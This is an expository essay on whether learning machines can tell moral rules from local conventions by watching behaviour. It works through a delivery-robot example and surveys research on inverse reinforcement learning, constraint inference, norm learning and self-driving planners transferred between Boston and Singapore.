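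These weights measure how important a rule is, not whether it is moral or conventional. A driver who is late for an appointment will break her promise to be punctual rather than drive on the wrong side of a busy road. A program that ranked the two rules by her behavior would therefore place the convention about which side to drive on above the moral rule about keeping promises.

### Bicchieri's conditional preferences

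Social scientists face a similar difficulty when they try to explain why a practice persists. In *The Grammar of Society* (2005), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes practices by whether people's preference for following them depends on their expectations. These may be empirical expectations, which are beliefs about what others do, or normative expectations, which are beliefs about what others think one ought to do. Suppose one father marries off his daughter at fifteen because his neighbors do the same and would think badly of him if he waited. Another would do it whatever his neighbors did or thought. An observer who only counts weddings can't tell the two fathers apart, but people campaigning against child marriage need to. If most fathers are like the first, the campaigners may have to change what fathers expect of one another. Changing those expectations would give the second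 father no reason to stop.

Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang turned this distinction into a diagnostic in *A Structured Approach to a Diagnostic of Collective Practices* (2014), with child marriage as their case study. The investigator starts with a common practice and asks whether people would prefer to follow it regardless of what others do and think. If they would, it is either a custom, which each person follows because it meets her own need, or a shared moral rule. If they wouldn't, the investigator asks which expectations matter. If expecting others to follow the practice is enough, it is a descriptive norm, a class that includes conventions such as keeping right. If people also need to believe that others think they should follow it, it is a social norm.

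The investigator can't get these answers from records of conduct. She has to use surveys, experiments or vignettes to measure people's expectations and find out whether different expectations would lead to different choices. For example, she could describe a family in a village where most parents have begun to wait until their daughters are older, and ask what the father will do. She could then change what the neighbors do or think and ask again. Like Turiel's interviewer, she keeps the act the same and varies a condition that stays fixed in ordinary life.

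Her categories do not exactly match a rule's status, because she asks what people would prefer to do and Turiel asks what would be wrong. A passenger may start pushing onto the bus once everyone else does, and still think that everyone, herself included, is behaving badly. Her preference for queuing depends on what others do, but her judgment that pushing is wrong does not. So even if the engineers could show that people's conduct depends on what others do, they would not have shown that the rule is conventional.

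### Simplicity

When two hypotheses fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. "Never shove" is shorter than "never shove while a ban is in force", so a learner that favors short rules will treat the ban on shoving as moral. It will also treat keeping right and shaking hands as moral, since "always keep right" is shorter than "keep right while that is the rule here". If the learner's programming language has a short expression for "follow the local rules", that one instruction can replace all three rules, and the learner will treat them all as conventional, including the ban on shoving. In both cases all three rules get the same status, because the length of the added condition doesn't depend on whether breaking a rule hurts anyone.

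Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a limit on using simplicity to choose between explanations of behavior, though for a different problem. In their setup, a machine is given a person's exact policy π, which specifies what she would do in every possible situation. It tries to split this policy into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns what she wants into actions and contains all her biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π. Every reward function has a compatible planner for any policy, because a planner can output π whatever the reward is.

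In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker with Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confident play that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other in this situation, but both lead her to call.

One might hope that a preference for short descriptions would at least rule out the absurd pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then construct three degenerate pairs that take little more than a description of the policy itself:

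- a planner that ignores the reward, with a reward of 0 everywhere
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else

In any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, the degenerate pairs are at most a small constant more complex than the simplest pairs that fit the behavior. Reversing both the planner and the reward also produces a pair of about the same complexity. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a person who pursues what she wants fairly sensibly from one who wants the opposite and systematically defeats herself. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any pair most people would consider reasonable is more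 complex than the degenerate ones.

The theorem is about planners and rewards, not moral or conventional rules. It also assumes a machine with far more information than the robot has. If the robot knew the citizens' full policy, it would know how they would behave the day after the council allowed shoving, which the log doesn't show. But the theorem suggests that even this might not settle the rule's status. If nobody shoved that day, it might be because they still thought it wrong, which would be a fact about their reward, or because they were acting from habit, which would be a fact about their planner.

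Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behavior. It can't derive these from observation alone. They point out that people constantly judge one another's motives and often agree, so people must already share some such assumptions.

### What norm-learning programs produce

Scheutz's group at Tufts University has argued that machines should represent norms explicitly instead of encoding them in a reward. Arnold and colleagues think that a machine that acts among people must be able to explain itself in terms of its intentions, reasons and norms, and what it would have done in other circumstances. Even if an IRL learner saw the right behavior in every state, they write, "it might know what to do, but not why to do it". They propose writing norms as logical formulas that people can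 read and correct, and that a machine can apply in states it has never visited.

*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) describes a robot that should care for a patient if and only if the patient's most recent signal was consent. At each step, the patient has a 10% chance of consenting and a 10% chance of withdrawing consent, and otherwise gives no signal. An ordinary reward function can't represent this norm because it depends only on the present state, and the robot's description of that state includes any current signal but no earlier ones. In each of 500 trials, a robot that had learned its rewards by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) took the wrong action in 30% to 70% of the steps.

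A designer could fix this by adding the patient's last signal to the state, but Kasenberg and his co-authors reply that she would already have to know the norm to know what to add. A formula in linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "until", can state the norm exactly. They think their program could in principle learn this formula from behavior, but they expect the search to take a long time.

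Explicit formulas would also give the designer somewhere to record a rule's status. She could add a proposition for "a ban is in force" and let the program choose between two candidates:

- always, no shoving
- always, if a ban is in force, no shoving

The program scores each formula on its length and on how much less the demonstrators violate it than a random agent does. In the robot's city a ban is always in force, so the two formulas get the same score for violations. The program would discard the second because it is longer, and would discard the conditional version of keeping right for the same reason. The logic can express the distinction, but the demonstrations give the program no basis for drawing it.

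A learner that assigns probabilities to norms can at least express uncertainty. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, put such a learner in a simulated world where agents gather apples that grow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Three experienced agents follow five norms, including one that forbids taking apples from another agent's territory and one that requires agents in the cleaner role to clean the river when more than 30% of it is dirty. A newcomer starts with a low probability for each of 68 candidate norms and watches the others act. It assumes that they know the real norms and follow them while pursuing their own interests. After each action, it computes how probable that action would be if a given candidate were the only norm, and adjusts the candidate's probability accordingly.

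The newcomer learned most of the norms within 300 steps, while earlier methods that learn habits without a model of the world needed millions. By the end, it had accepted on average 83% of the norms the experienced agents followed, but these made up only 32% of all the norms it accepted. When the experienced agents followed only one norm, that share fell to 6%.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan found two main reasons. The cleaners kept the river fairly clean, so nobody ever moved around when more than 55% of it was dirty, and some newcomers concluded that a norm forbade it. The newcomers also accepted several overlapping versions of the same norm, such as cleaning thresholds of 30% and 40%. The program updates each candidate norm separately, so accepting one explanation of the agents' behavior does not lower the probability it assigns to the others.

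Better inference would not tell the learner a norm's status, though it might remove many of these errors. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan define a norm as a function that returns 1 if a history of behavior violates it and 0 if it doesn't, and each agent attaches a penalty to violating it. Their norms can include territories and roles, but not who made the norm, who could lift it, or whether breaking it would be wrong if nobody followed it. The ban on taking another agent's apples has no exception for an owner who offers them, so the learner would make the same mistake as the robot that refuses the garden owner's invitation.

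In another experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three learners together with no experienced agents to watch. The learners still converged on a shared set of norms, many of which served no useful purpose. Each learner began by assuming that shared norms might exist, tried some out, and treated the others' trials as evidence.

### What children add to what they see

Young children also infer norms from very little evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, a newcomer to a community has to recognize that a norm governs some behavior and then work out what the rule is, and children do much of this without deliberate teaching. In 2016, Marco Schmidt and colleagues reported that three-year-olds infer a norm after seeing an adult perform a single action, even when the adult says and does nothing to suggest a rule. The children objected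 when someone else acted differently. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* reports that three-year-olds protest when someone uses an object "incorrectly" after seeing an adult use it only once.

One action is even weaker evidence than the robot's log. It doesn't show that other people do the same thing, let alone that they ought to. The children must have already assumed that the way adults handle things is the way people are supposed to handle them. They may well have learned this from three years of watching adults, but they couldn't have learned it from the one action they saw in the experiment.

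The assumption may begin to form much earlier. *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms* (Köster and Hepach, 2024) measured the pupils of 11-month-olds, which widen when the infants are surprised. The infants showed surprise when others disapproved of someone who had behaved like the rest of the group or approved of someone who had behaved differently. However, these infants saw how people reacted to one another, which is different data from a record of what people do.

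A child who protests has inferred that there is a rule, but the protest alone doesn't show what status she gives it. She might think it applies only in this game, or to everyone everywhere. By about four, though, most children give Turiel's interviewer different answers about hitting and about wearing pajamas to school. They probably know few, if any, schools that allow either. A general tendency to infer what people ought to do from what they do can't explain the difference, so the children must also be using something that distinguishes the two acts.

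## What goes wrong when a learned rule is carried to a new place

A child who treats hitting differently from wearing pajamas to school has some idea which rules to check on her first day at a new school. The delivery robot has no basis for choosing which of its rules to check. Suppose its company ships it to a second city, where people keep left, greet one another with a small bow, and also don't shove. The company has no footage from that city, so the robot arrives with three rules of the same form and the probabilities its designers gave them before filming began.

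The robot overextends a rule when it follows a local convention in a place where the convention doesn't hold, such as by keeping right where people keep left or holding out its gripper to people who bow. It underextends a rule when it drops a prohibition that still holds. For example, it might discover that people here keep left, conclude that rules from home don't count, and push through a crowded doorway. Keeping all three rules or dropping all three therefore leads to a mistake. To avoid both kinds, the robot would have to drop the first two rules and keep the third, but nothing in the log justifies treating them differently.

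### The cost of each mistake

A robot that can't find out whether a rule still holds can at least compare the costs of being wrong. Suppose that shoving someone where the ban holds does 50 units of damage, and that waiting at a doorway where shoving is acceptable wastes 1 unit. Let p be the probability that the ban holds in the new city. Dropping the ban then costs 50p on average, and keeping it costs 1 × (1 − p). The robot should keep the ban whenever

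50p > 1 − p, that is, whenever p > 1/51 ≈ 0.02.

The robot should therefore keep waiting at doorways even if it is 97% sure that the new city allows shoving. If the log leaves it only 50% sure, it can easily make a sensible choice without knowing whether the rule is moral or conventional, because dropping the ban has an expected loss of 25 and keeping it has an expected loss of 0.5.

The same calculation works for other rules. If wrongly dropping a rule causes a loss of u and needlessly keeping it causes a loss of o, the robot should keep the rule when p exceeds o/(o + u). The losses below are only illustrations.

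| Rule from home | Cost of wrongly dropping it | Cost of needlessly keeping it | Keep it if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not shove | 50 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Shake hands | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Do not drive on the left | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 |

The row for shoving suggests a general policy of keeping the rule when unsure. That policy works at the doorway because a robot that doesn't push can wait, and waiting does little harm anywhere. It fails for the company's vans, because a van that keeps driving on the right in a left-hand country faces oncoming traffic and may crash. A learner still at 50% after reading the log has only an even chance of guessing correctly, and would do far better to ask someone before setting off.

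Caution can also hamper a robot that has many doubtful rules. Programs that infer norms from behavior can pick up bans that nobody intended, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomers did. Suppose the robot suspects 200 bans, on things like carrying ladders or walking backwards, and each has a 3% chance of being real. If breaking a real ban counts as a loss of 50 and obeying a false one as a loss of 1, the robot should keep them all, since 3% is above the threshold. On average six of the bans are real, so dropping all 200 would mean a loss of 300. But keeping them still means a loss of 194 in pointless detours and delays, and the robot would deliver few parcels.

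The penalties have to come from outside the log. A designer who assigns 50 to a shove and 1 to a missed handshake already knows that a shove hurts someone and a missed handshake is only awkward, which is much of what the robot was supposed to learn.

### Rewards that agree at home and disagree abroad

An engineer might hope that the robot has learned something deeper than a list of bans. If IRL recovered what the walkers want, the robot could work out how to achieve it in the second city. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that such transfer, or using what was learned in one setting to act in another, is one of the key arguments for learning rewards.

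Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the usual methods cannot guarantee that a learned rule will carry over to a new place. Their theorem is about how the environment responds to an agent, which is described by a transition function τ that gives the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The reward R(s, a, s′) may depend on the starting state, the action and the next state. A behavioral model specifies how an agent with a given reward behaves, for instance that it always takes the best action.

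Two reward functions can divide their rewards differently among the possible results of an action and still give the action the same average. Skalse and Abate call this difference S′-redistribution. R₁ and R₂ differ by S′-redistribution under τ if, for every state and action,

E[R₁(s, a, S′)] = E[R₂(s, a, S′)],

where the next state S′ follows the probabilities in τ. An agent who plans by averages behaves identically under both. Results that never occur under τ don't affect the average, so the two functions can assign them any values at all.

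Theorem 52 covers every behavioral model that predicts the same behavior for rewards that differ only by S′-redistribution. Suppose a learner observes behavior under τ₁ and wants to use the reward under τ₂. If τ₁ and τ₂ differ, even in a single state, then some pair of reward functions produces the same behavior under τ₁ but has different optimal policies under τ₂. The learner cannot determine which of the two is right from any amount of data from the original environment. The theorem applies to the three most common models in IRL, which describe agents that always act optimally, agents that choose better actions with exponentially higher probability, as the couriers at the doorway did, and agents that pursue reward while keeping their choices as random as they can.

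For example, when the robot meets a walker on a pavement, it can keep right or keep left. At home, keeping right leads to a collision 10% of the time and keeping left 90% of the time. In the second city, these figures are reversed. One reward function, the collision reward, is −5 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Another, the side reward, is −0.5 for keeping right and −4.5 for keeping left, whether or not there is a collision. The table gives the average reward for each choice.

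| | Right, at home | Left, at home | Right, second city | Left, second city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Collision reward** | −0.5 | −4.5 | −4.5 | −0.5 |
| **Side reward** | −0.5 | −4.5 | −0.5 | −4.5 |

At home the two rows match, so the rewards differ only by S′-redistribution. A noisily optimal walker with either reward keeps right with probability

e^(−0.5) / (e^(−0.5) + e^(−4.5)) ≈ 0.982.

The home footage is therefore equally probable under both rewards. In the second city, a robot with the collision reward keeps left 98.2% of the time and collides in about 11% of its encounters, the same collision rate as at home. A robot with the side reward still keeps right 98.2% of the time and collides in about 89% of its encounters.

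A learned rule can also go wrong when the environment changes less drastically than a reversal. Skalse and Abate describe an agent on a slippery grid, where an attempt to step right lands it on the square to the right, above right or below right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these three results, and another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1. If the leftward results have the opposite values and straight vertical moves earn 0, the two functions give every action the same average reward on the slippery grid. Once the agent's steps become reliable, stepping right earns 1 under one function and −1 under the other. Skalse and Abate also prove that, however slightly the transition function changes, two reward functions that fit the old behavior can be as far apart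 in the new environment as their measure of distance allows. A similar theorem holds if the transitions stay the same but the agent discounts future rewards at a different rate in the new setting.

These results concern the worst case, so they show only that a learner might pick a reward that fails in a new environment. Skalse and Abate note that if the true reward is probably simple and the learner prefers simple rewards, the learned reward may be close to the true one with high probability, although this requires further conditions. Data from several environments can also reduce the ambiguity.

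A designer could instead remove the ambiguity by making an assumption. If she allows rewards to depend only on results, the side reward is ruled out and the robot adapts to the second city. If she allows them to depend only on the situation and the action, as some earlier work on IRL did, the collision reward is ruled out and the robot keeps right wherever it goes. She can't tell from the footage which assumption to make, and neither suits every rule. A believer who keeps a dietary law while traveling cares about what she eats, whatever the result, so a reward based only on results would misdescribe her.

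The difficulty goes beyond IRL. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) write that one challenge for agents that learn from people's feedback on their behavior is that the agents' moral behavior cannot be reproduced in new environments.

### A changed convention as a change of dynamics

Skalse and Abate's theorem isn't about norms, so applying it to the pavement requires interpreting other people's conduct as part of the robot's environment. The pavement and the bodies on it may be the same in both cities, but the result of the robot stepping right depends on where the oncoming walker steps, which the local convention largely determines. If the convention changes, so does the transition function. This interpretation is approximate, because walkers also react to the robot, and a stricter treatment would model them as agents with their own aims. But one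 robot among thousands of pedestrians will hardly alter a city's custom, so it is reasonable to treat the custom as fixed.

On this view, a learner overextends a rule when it mistakes a means for an end. A robot that learned "avoid collisions" can work out which side to take once it knows how people in the second city move, but one that learned only "keep right" can't, because nothing in its reward refers to the purpose of keeping right. The same is true of greetings. A robot has a reason to bow in the second city if its reward depends on whether the acquaintance feels properly greeted, but if the reward is for the handshake itself, it will keep trying to shake hands.

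Rewards for results are not always the safer choice for designers, as the rule against shoving shows. At the doorway, pushing was worth 10 and waiting 9. Suppose that at home every shove provokes an angry shout. A penalty of 2 for either shoving or being shouted at would then lower the value of pushing to 8, so either could explain why couriers wait. Now suppose people in the second city dislike being shoved just as much but are too polite to shout. Pushing is still worth 8 to a robot that learned the penalty for shoving, but it is worth 10 to a robot that learned the penalty for shouts, so the second robot will start to shove.

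That is underextension, and it comes from the same ambiguity as the overextended rule about sides. Injuries, shouts and shoves always occur together in the home footage, so the footage doesn't show which of them to avoid. A reward for results adapts to local conduct, but this helps only if the learner has found the results that matter. A penalty for injuries, for example, would have kept the robot from shoving in both cities.

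### Constraints that contain the old surroundings

Constraint inference, which looks for what people must not do instead of what they want, can also get the rule wrong. Qadri and colleagues imagine a driver who crosses a forest without hitting a tree. A learner that studies her routes infers a forbidden region larger than the area the trees occupy.

A car that travels at 10 meters per second and can slow down by 5 meters per second each second needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 meters to stop. If a tree is 6 meters ahead and the car can't steer around it in time, the car will hit it, though it hasn't yet. A competent driver never gets into that position, so her demonstrations contain neither collisions nor the moments just before an unavoidable one. Engineers call the states in which failure has happened the failure set. The states from which failure is unavoidable form a backward reachable tube, which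 includes the failure set.

Qadri and colleagues prove that a driver who avoids only the failure set and a driver who avoids the whole tube have the same best policies, so a learner can't tell from safe demonstrations which driver it is watching. They also prove that an idealized constraint learner recovers the tube. The proof assumes that the learner solves its optimization problems perfectly and that the expert chooses randomly enough to sometimes visit each state outside the tube. Demonstrations of many tasks make the second assumption easier to meet, because together they cover more of the safe states.

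They then tested this with two simulated cars that had to reach various goals without hitting a round obstacle. One car was agile, and the other had less than half its ability to change speed and direction. A standard method learned a constraint from about 200 demonstrations with each car. Both constraints resembled the tubes that Qadri and colleagues had separately computed from the equations of motion. The clumsy car's tube was noticeably larger than the obstacle. The agile car's tube was nearly the same as the obstacle, which may be why earlier experiments, many of them with agile systems, seemed to show that the learner had found the obstacle itself.

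The size of the tube depends on the car, so the learned constraint does too. A car with brakes twice as good needs only 5 meters to stop, but it will stay 10 meters from the obstacle if it obeys a constraint learned from the weaker car. A constraint learned from a very agile car does no harm in a clumsy one, because it covers little more than the obstacle and the clumsy car's planner can add its own stopping distance. A constraint learned from a moderately agile car makes the clumsy car too cautious, because its planner adds the full stopping distance to a tube that already extends past the obstacle. Zhang and colleagues also analyze how errors in a learned model of the dynamics affect the recovered constraint.

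In these cases the cars differ only in agility, and the worst result is wasted time. A reversed convention has worse results. At home, oncoming walkers approach on the robot's left, so a robot on the left with someone directly in front of it is about to collide. Those positions belong to the tube, and the learner forbids them along with collisions. In the second city, the left is the safe side, but the inherited constraint forbids it. If the robot correctly predicts that people now approach on its right, it cannot go forward on either side. Qadri and colleagues note that a borrowed constraint can leave a planner with no feasible policy, as would happen here. If the robot still predicts people's movements from its home footage, it goes right and walks into them.

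So even a learner designed to find "no collisions" may carry over "keep right" as well. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint under each of several dynamics and keeping only what all of those constraints forbid. They also raise the possibility of describing situations in terms that don't depend on the dynamics. On a pavement, that might mean recording the distance to the nearest person instead of the side the robot is on. But a designer who leaves out the side has already decided that it doesn't matter in itself.

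### Cars that change sides

The best evidence about carrying a convention across a border comes from self-driving software, because public datasets include traffic from Boston, where drivers keep right, and Singapore, where they keep left. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports a test of SparseDrive, a planner that learns from recordings of human driving. The researchers trained it only on the Boston recordings, about 56% of the dataset's training recordings, and then tested it in three districts of Singapore. Path error is the average distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took. The columns headed "adapted" show results with a method that adjusts the planner while it runs.

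| Test area | Path error | Collision rate | Path error, adapted | Collision rate, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% | – | – |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 0.51% | 1.25 m | 0.47% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.45% | 0.90 m | 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.10% | 0.98 m | 0.06% |

The path error roughly doubled and the collision rate rose at least tenfold, though from a very low level. Adapting the planners while driving recovered between a tenth and a little under half of the loss. *RoCA* (2025) reports similar gains from a module that makes such planners more robust. For SparseDrive, again moved from Boston to Singapore, the module reduced the path error from 0.544 to 0.492 meters and the collision rate from 0.114% to 0.096%. RoCA's starting figures differ too much from those in the table for a direct comparison.

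Neither test shows how much of the damage comes from the side of the road, since Singapore also has different junctions, lane layouts and driving habits. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a program to imitate Boston drivers and ran it in a simulation of Singapore, where its mistakes affected the rest of the drive. It reached its goal in 42% of runs. It left the road in 36%, ran out of time in about 21%, and collided with another vehicle in only 4% (a few runs included both a collision and leaving the road). Most of these failures don't look like encounters with oncoming traffic, although a car that drifts to the wrong side can also end up off the road.

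Collisions were more common in the opposite direction, when a program trained in Singapore drove in Boston. About 11% of those runs included a collision. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, a car drifts left into the oncoming lane and hits another head-on after 3.6 seconds. By the end, three of the four cars under the program's control have crashed and none has reached its goal. This is a clear case of overextension, though only in simulation, where the same program drove every moving vehicle and no human could swerve out of the way.

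More demonstrations helped less than simulated practice. A program that imitated drivers in 3,200 nine-second scenes recorded in Singapore, eight hours in total, succeeded in 55% of runs. Wang and colleagues instead used no Singaporean demonstrations. They gave the Boston program a map of Singapore and rough figures for speed limits and traffic density, then let copies of it drive among one another for a billion simulated steps. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal, −0.75 for a collision and −0.75 for leaving the road. A further penalty discouraged the program from departing from its Boston habits, so it changed them only where the gain in reward outweighed the penalty. Success rose to between 87% and 94%, depending on which stage of training they used, and the driving more closely resembled that of real Singaporean drivers.

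That reward doesn't specify left or right, so the result fits the idea that a learner with the correct goals can find the local means of reaching them. But the program had to practice in the new surroundings. When Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of practice only in Boston, the program improved much less in Singapore, because it had practiced Boston's solutions. The map also helped a great deal. It recorded the direction of traffic as well as the layout of the roads, so the program didn't have to discover from crashes alone that Singapore drives on the left.

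*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Applied Intuition and researchers at Berkeley, goes further by training a driving program without any human demonstrations. The program learns entirely from rewards, in simulated traffic on real maps. The paper reports that it can drive in cities where it never trained, and that left-hand driving emerged without explicit supervision. But the map gives each lane a legal direction and the reward penalizes driving against it, which is a form of supervision. A program could learn "follow the direction of the lane" in America and apply that rule unchanged in Singapore, because the map supplies the local convention.

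Storing a driving convention as "follow the direction of the lane" instead of "keep right" is useful because the rule then also holds in countries that drive on the left. This works only if someone has recorded the local convention and the machine can read it.

Companies that learn from human driving have also reported quick adaptation, but so far mostly in their own announcements. In March 2025 Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, claimed that its system had adapted from British to American roads (UKTN, 2025). According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the company used 500 hours of additional American data, collected over eight weeks, and approached the performance it had reached in Britain. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reproduces a company chart captioned as showing full parity. If the claim is right, 500 hours is little for a change of driving side along with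 new signs, right turns on red and freeway merging. But it is about sixty times the eight hours of Singapore scenes that Wang and colleagues' imitator had, and it is footage from the new place, which the delivery robot lacks.

Maps help the robot even less than they help a car. Wang and colleagues say that local driving culture and social conventions remain hard to capture through the structure of a map. Surveyors have at least drawn every lane of the roads, but no comparable map shows where people bow. The driving programs also didn't learn from human drivers that collisions are bad. Their designers put a penalty for collisions into the reward, and it applied in both Boston and Singapore because the designers had decided that it should.

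## Variation across communities as evidence

Suppose the company also films the second city, and the new log shows people keeping left, bowing to acquaintances and waiting at crowded doorways. A designer could then test the rules by comparing the two logs. Behavior that differs between the cities probably reflects a convention, and behavior that stays the same probably reflects a moral prohibition. This test gives the right answer for all three of the robot's rules. The second log may also provide evidence that the home log could never contain, because some rule from home may not be in force there. How useful that evidence is depends largely on what the designer already knows about the city.

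### Two cities and one act

We can compare two hypotheses about how people in both cities judge an act that people at home avoid. On the general hypothesis, they think the act is wrong whether or not a local rule forbids it. On the local hypothesis, they think it is wrong only where a rule is in force. As before, people who think an act is wrong slip and do it 1% of the time. We assume that people who see nothing wrong with it do it on 30% of the occasions when it would help them.

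Suppose the designer knows that the second city has no rule against the act. The footage shows ten occasions on which someone could have gained by doing it, and nobody does. The probability of this is 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904 under the general hypothesis and 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028 under the local one. The evidence therefore favors the general hypothesis by about 32 to 1 and raises the learner's probability for it from 0.5 to 0.97, whereas unlimited footage from home would have left that probability at 0.5.

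But the designer will rarely know that a city has no rule. She can look up its laws, but few cities write down their rules about shoving or greeting. She can't learn it from the footage either, because constraint inference would take ten missed opportunities as a sign that the second city has a ban of its own. Suppose she gives only a 30% chance that the city lacks the rule. The local hypothesis now gives the footage a probability of

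0.7 × 0.904 + 0.3 × 0.028 ≈ 0.64,

and the ratio falls to 0.904/0.64, or about 1.4. The learner moves from 0.5 to 0.59. Longer filming barely helps. If people go on avoiding the act, the ratio can't rise above 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43, because the local hypothesis can always explain their restraint by a local ban.

The result is very different if three people do the act in those ten chances.

| Second city's footage | Designer knows there is no rule | 30% chance that there is no rule |
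|---|---|---|
| Nobody does it | 32 to 1 for the general hypothesis | 1.4 to 1 for the general hypothesis |
| Three people do it | 2,400 to 1 for the local hypothesis | 720 to 1 for the local hypothesis |

A difference between cities is strong evidence even for a designer who knew little beforehand, because if people in one city do the act freely, no effective ban is in force there. A similarity is weak evidence, because people may avoid the act in the second city only because it has its own local ban. The test is therefore most informative about the side of the pavement and the handshake, and least informative about shoving, where a mistake would hurt someone.

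The act also has to be tempting. If people who saw nothing wrong with it would do it only 2% of the time, ten occasions on which it didn't happen would favor the general hypothesis by just 1.1 to 1, even in a city known to have no rule against it.

All of these figures also depend on the assumption that people in the two cities think alike about the act and differ only in the rules they live under. The mathematical work on learning from several environments makes a similar assumption.

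### What a second environment adds in theory

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when two demonstrators, whom they call experts, are enough to determine a reward. Their experts pursue reward while keeping their choices somewhat random, and the learner knows exactly how each expert behaves in every state. For a single expert with policy π, transition function T and discount factor γ, the reward must have the form

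r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′) + v(s),

where the sum runs over the next states s′ and λ is the weight the expert puts on randomness. The function v gives the total that the expert can expect from each state onward. The learner doesn't know v, and any choice of v yields a reward that explains the behavior perfectly. One expert therefore leaves as many unknown numbers as there are states.

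A second expert in different surroundings supplies another equation of this form, with a different T and a different v. If both experts have the same reward, the two right-hand sides must be equal for every state and action. With |S| states and |A| actions, that makes |S| × |A| equations in 2|S| unknowns. Rolland and colleagues build a matrix with one row of blocks for each action a,

[ I − γ₁T₁ₐ    I − γ₂T₂ₐ ],

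where I is the identity matrix and T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ hold the two experts' transition probabilities for that action. They prove that the learner can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank of this matrix, which counts its independent columns, is 2|S| − 1. The constant always remains unknown, because adding the same amount to every reward changes nobody's behavior. In one test, the experts moved around a grid of 100 squares on which their steps went astray at different rates. The condition held, and the program recovered the reward.

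The pavement example shows why a second environment can help so much. At home, a penalty for collisions and a penalty for stepping left explained the footage equally well. In the second city, a walker who dislikes collisions keeps left 98.2% of the time, while one who dislikes the left side does so 1.8% of the time. Each walker who keeps left there multiplies the odds in favor of the collision penalty by about 55. After ten such walkers, the odds are more than 10¹⁷ to 1.

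Two environments can also satisfy the rank condition and still be nearly useless for identifying the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with a good state and a bad one. In one environment, the expert's actions don't affect the next state. In the other, a single choice has a very small effect on it. The rank condition holds, but a reward with the signs reversed fits both experts' behavior almost as well as the true one. In a third environment, where actions decide the next state, a learner with the reversed reward tries to leave the good state.

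Real footage is finite, so a learner can only find a reward under which the experts are nearly optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no rank condition with an angle θ that measures how much the two environments differ. If each expert is within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, the loss in any new environment is at most

ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ/2)),

where η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. When θ is small, halving it makes this bound about four times as large. In their simulations on a windy grid, two experts faced winds from different directions, and the learned reward transferred better when the wind was stronger and the environments differed more. A company that could choose its second city should therefore choose one where life is very different.

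A learner doesn't always need the exact reward. Rolland and colleagues show that a reward fitted to two environments will work in a third if observing an expert in the third would not narrow the reward down any further. They also prove that no number of experts can identify the reward if the situation includes something that changes on its own, such as the weather. For a single pedestrian, the council's bans are like the weather, since nothing she does will change them. Some of what stays unknown is harmless, because how much she enjoys living under a ban, for example, affects none of her choices. In a windy grid with 400 states, observing four experts never identified the reward but was enough to train an agent that behaved optimally under winds it had not seen.

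These theorems assume that the surroundings vary but the reward stays fixed. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour state that every expert is optimal for "the same unrevealed reward". But a robot that learns norms doesn't know whether two communities share a reward. People in the second city may bow because they want a proper greeting, as people at home do, but expect a different gesture. Or they may value bowing itself, as people at home value handshakes. If the learner lets each city have its own reward, each city adds its own |S| unknowns, and footage from the second city gives no information about the first city's reward.

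It is reasonable to assume that the two cities share a reward when the rule is about which side of the pavement to walk on, because hardly anyone doubts that people in both cities dislike collisions. The assumption is much less safe for a dietary law, or for a harm that one community condemns and another accepts. A designer can use the theory to work out what follows from a shared reward, but she needs other evidence to decide whether the two cities share one.

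### Methods that separate the shared from the individual

Other programs look for constraints that hold across people with different goals. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) gives the example of a self-driving car that must avoid the scene of an accident wherever it is going. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two friends in a kitchen, one making toast and the other washing up, neither of whom should break the plates.

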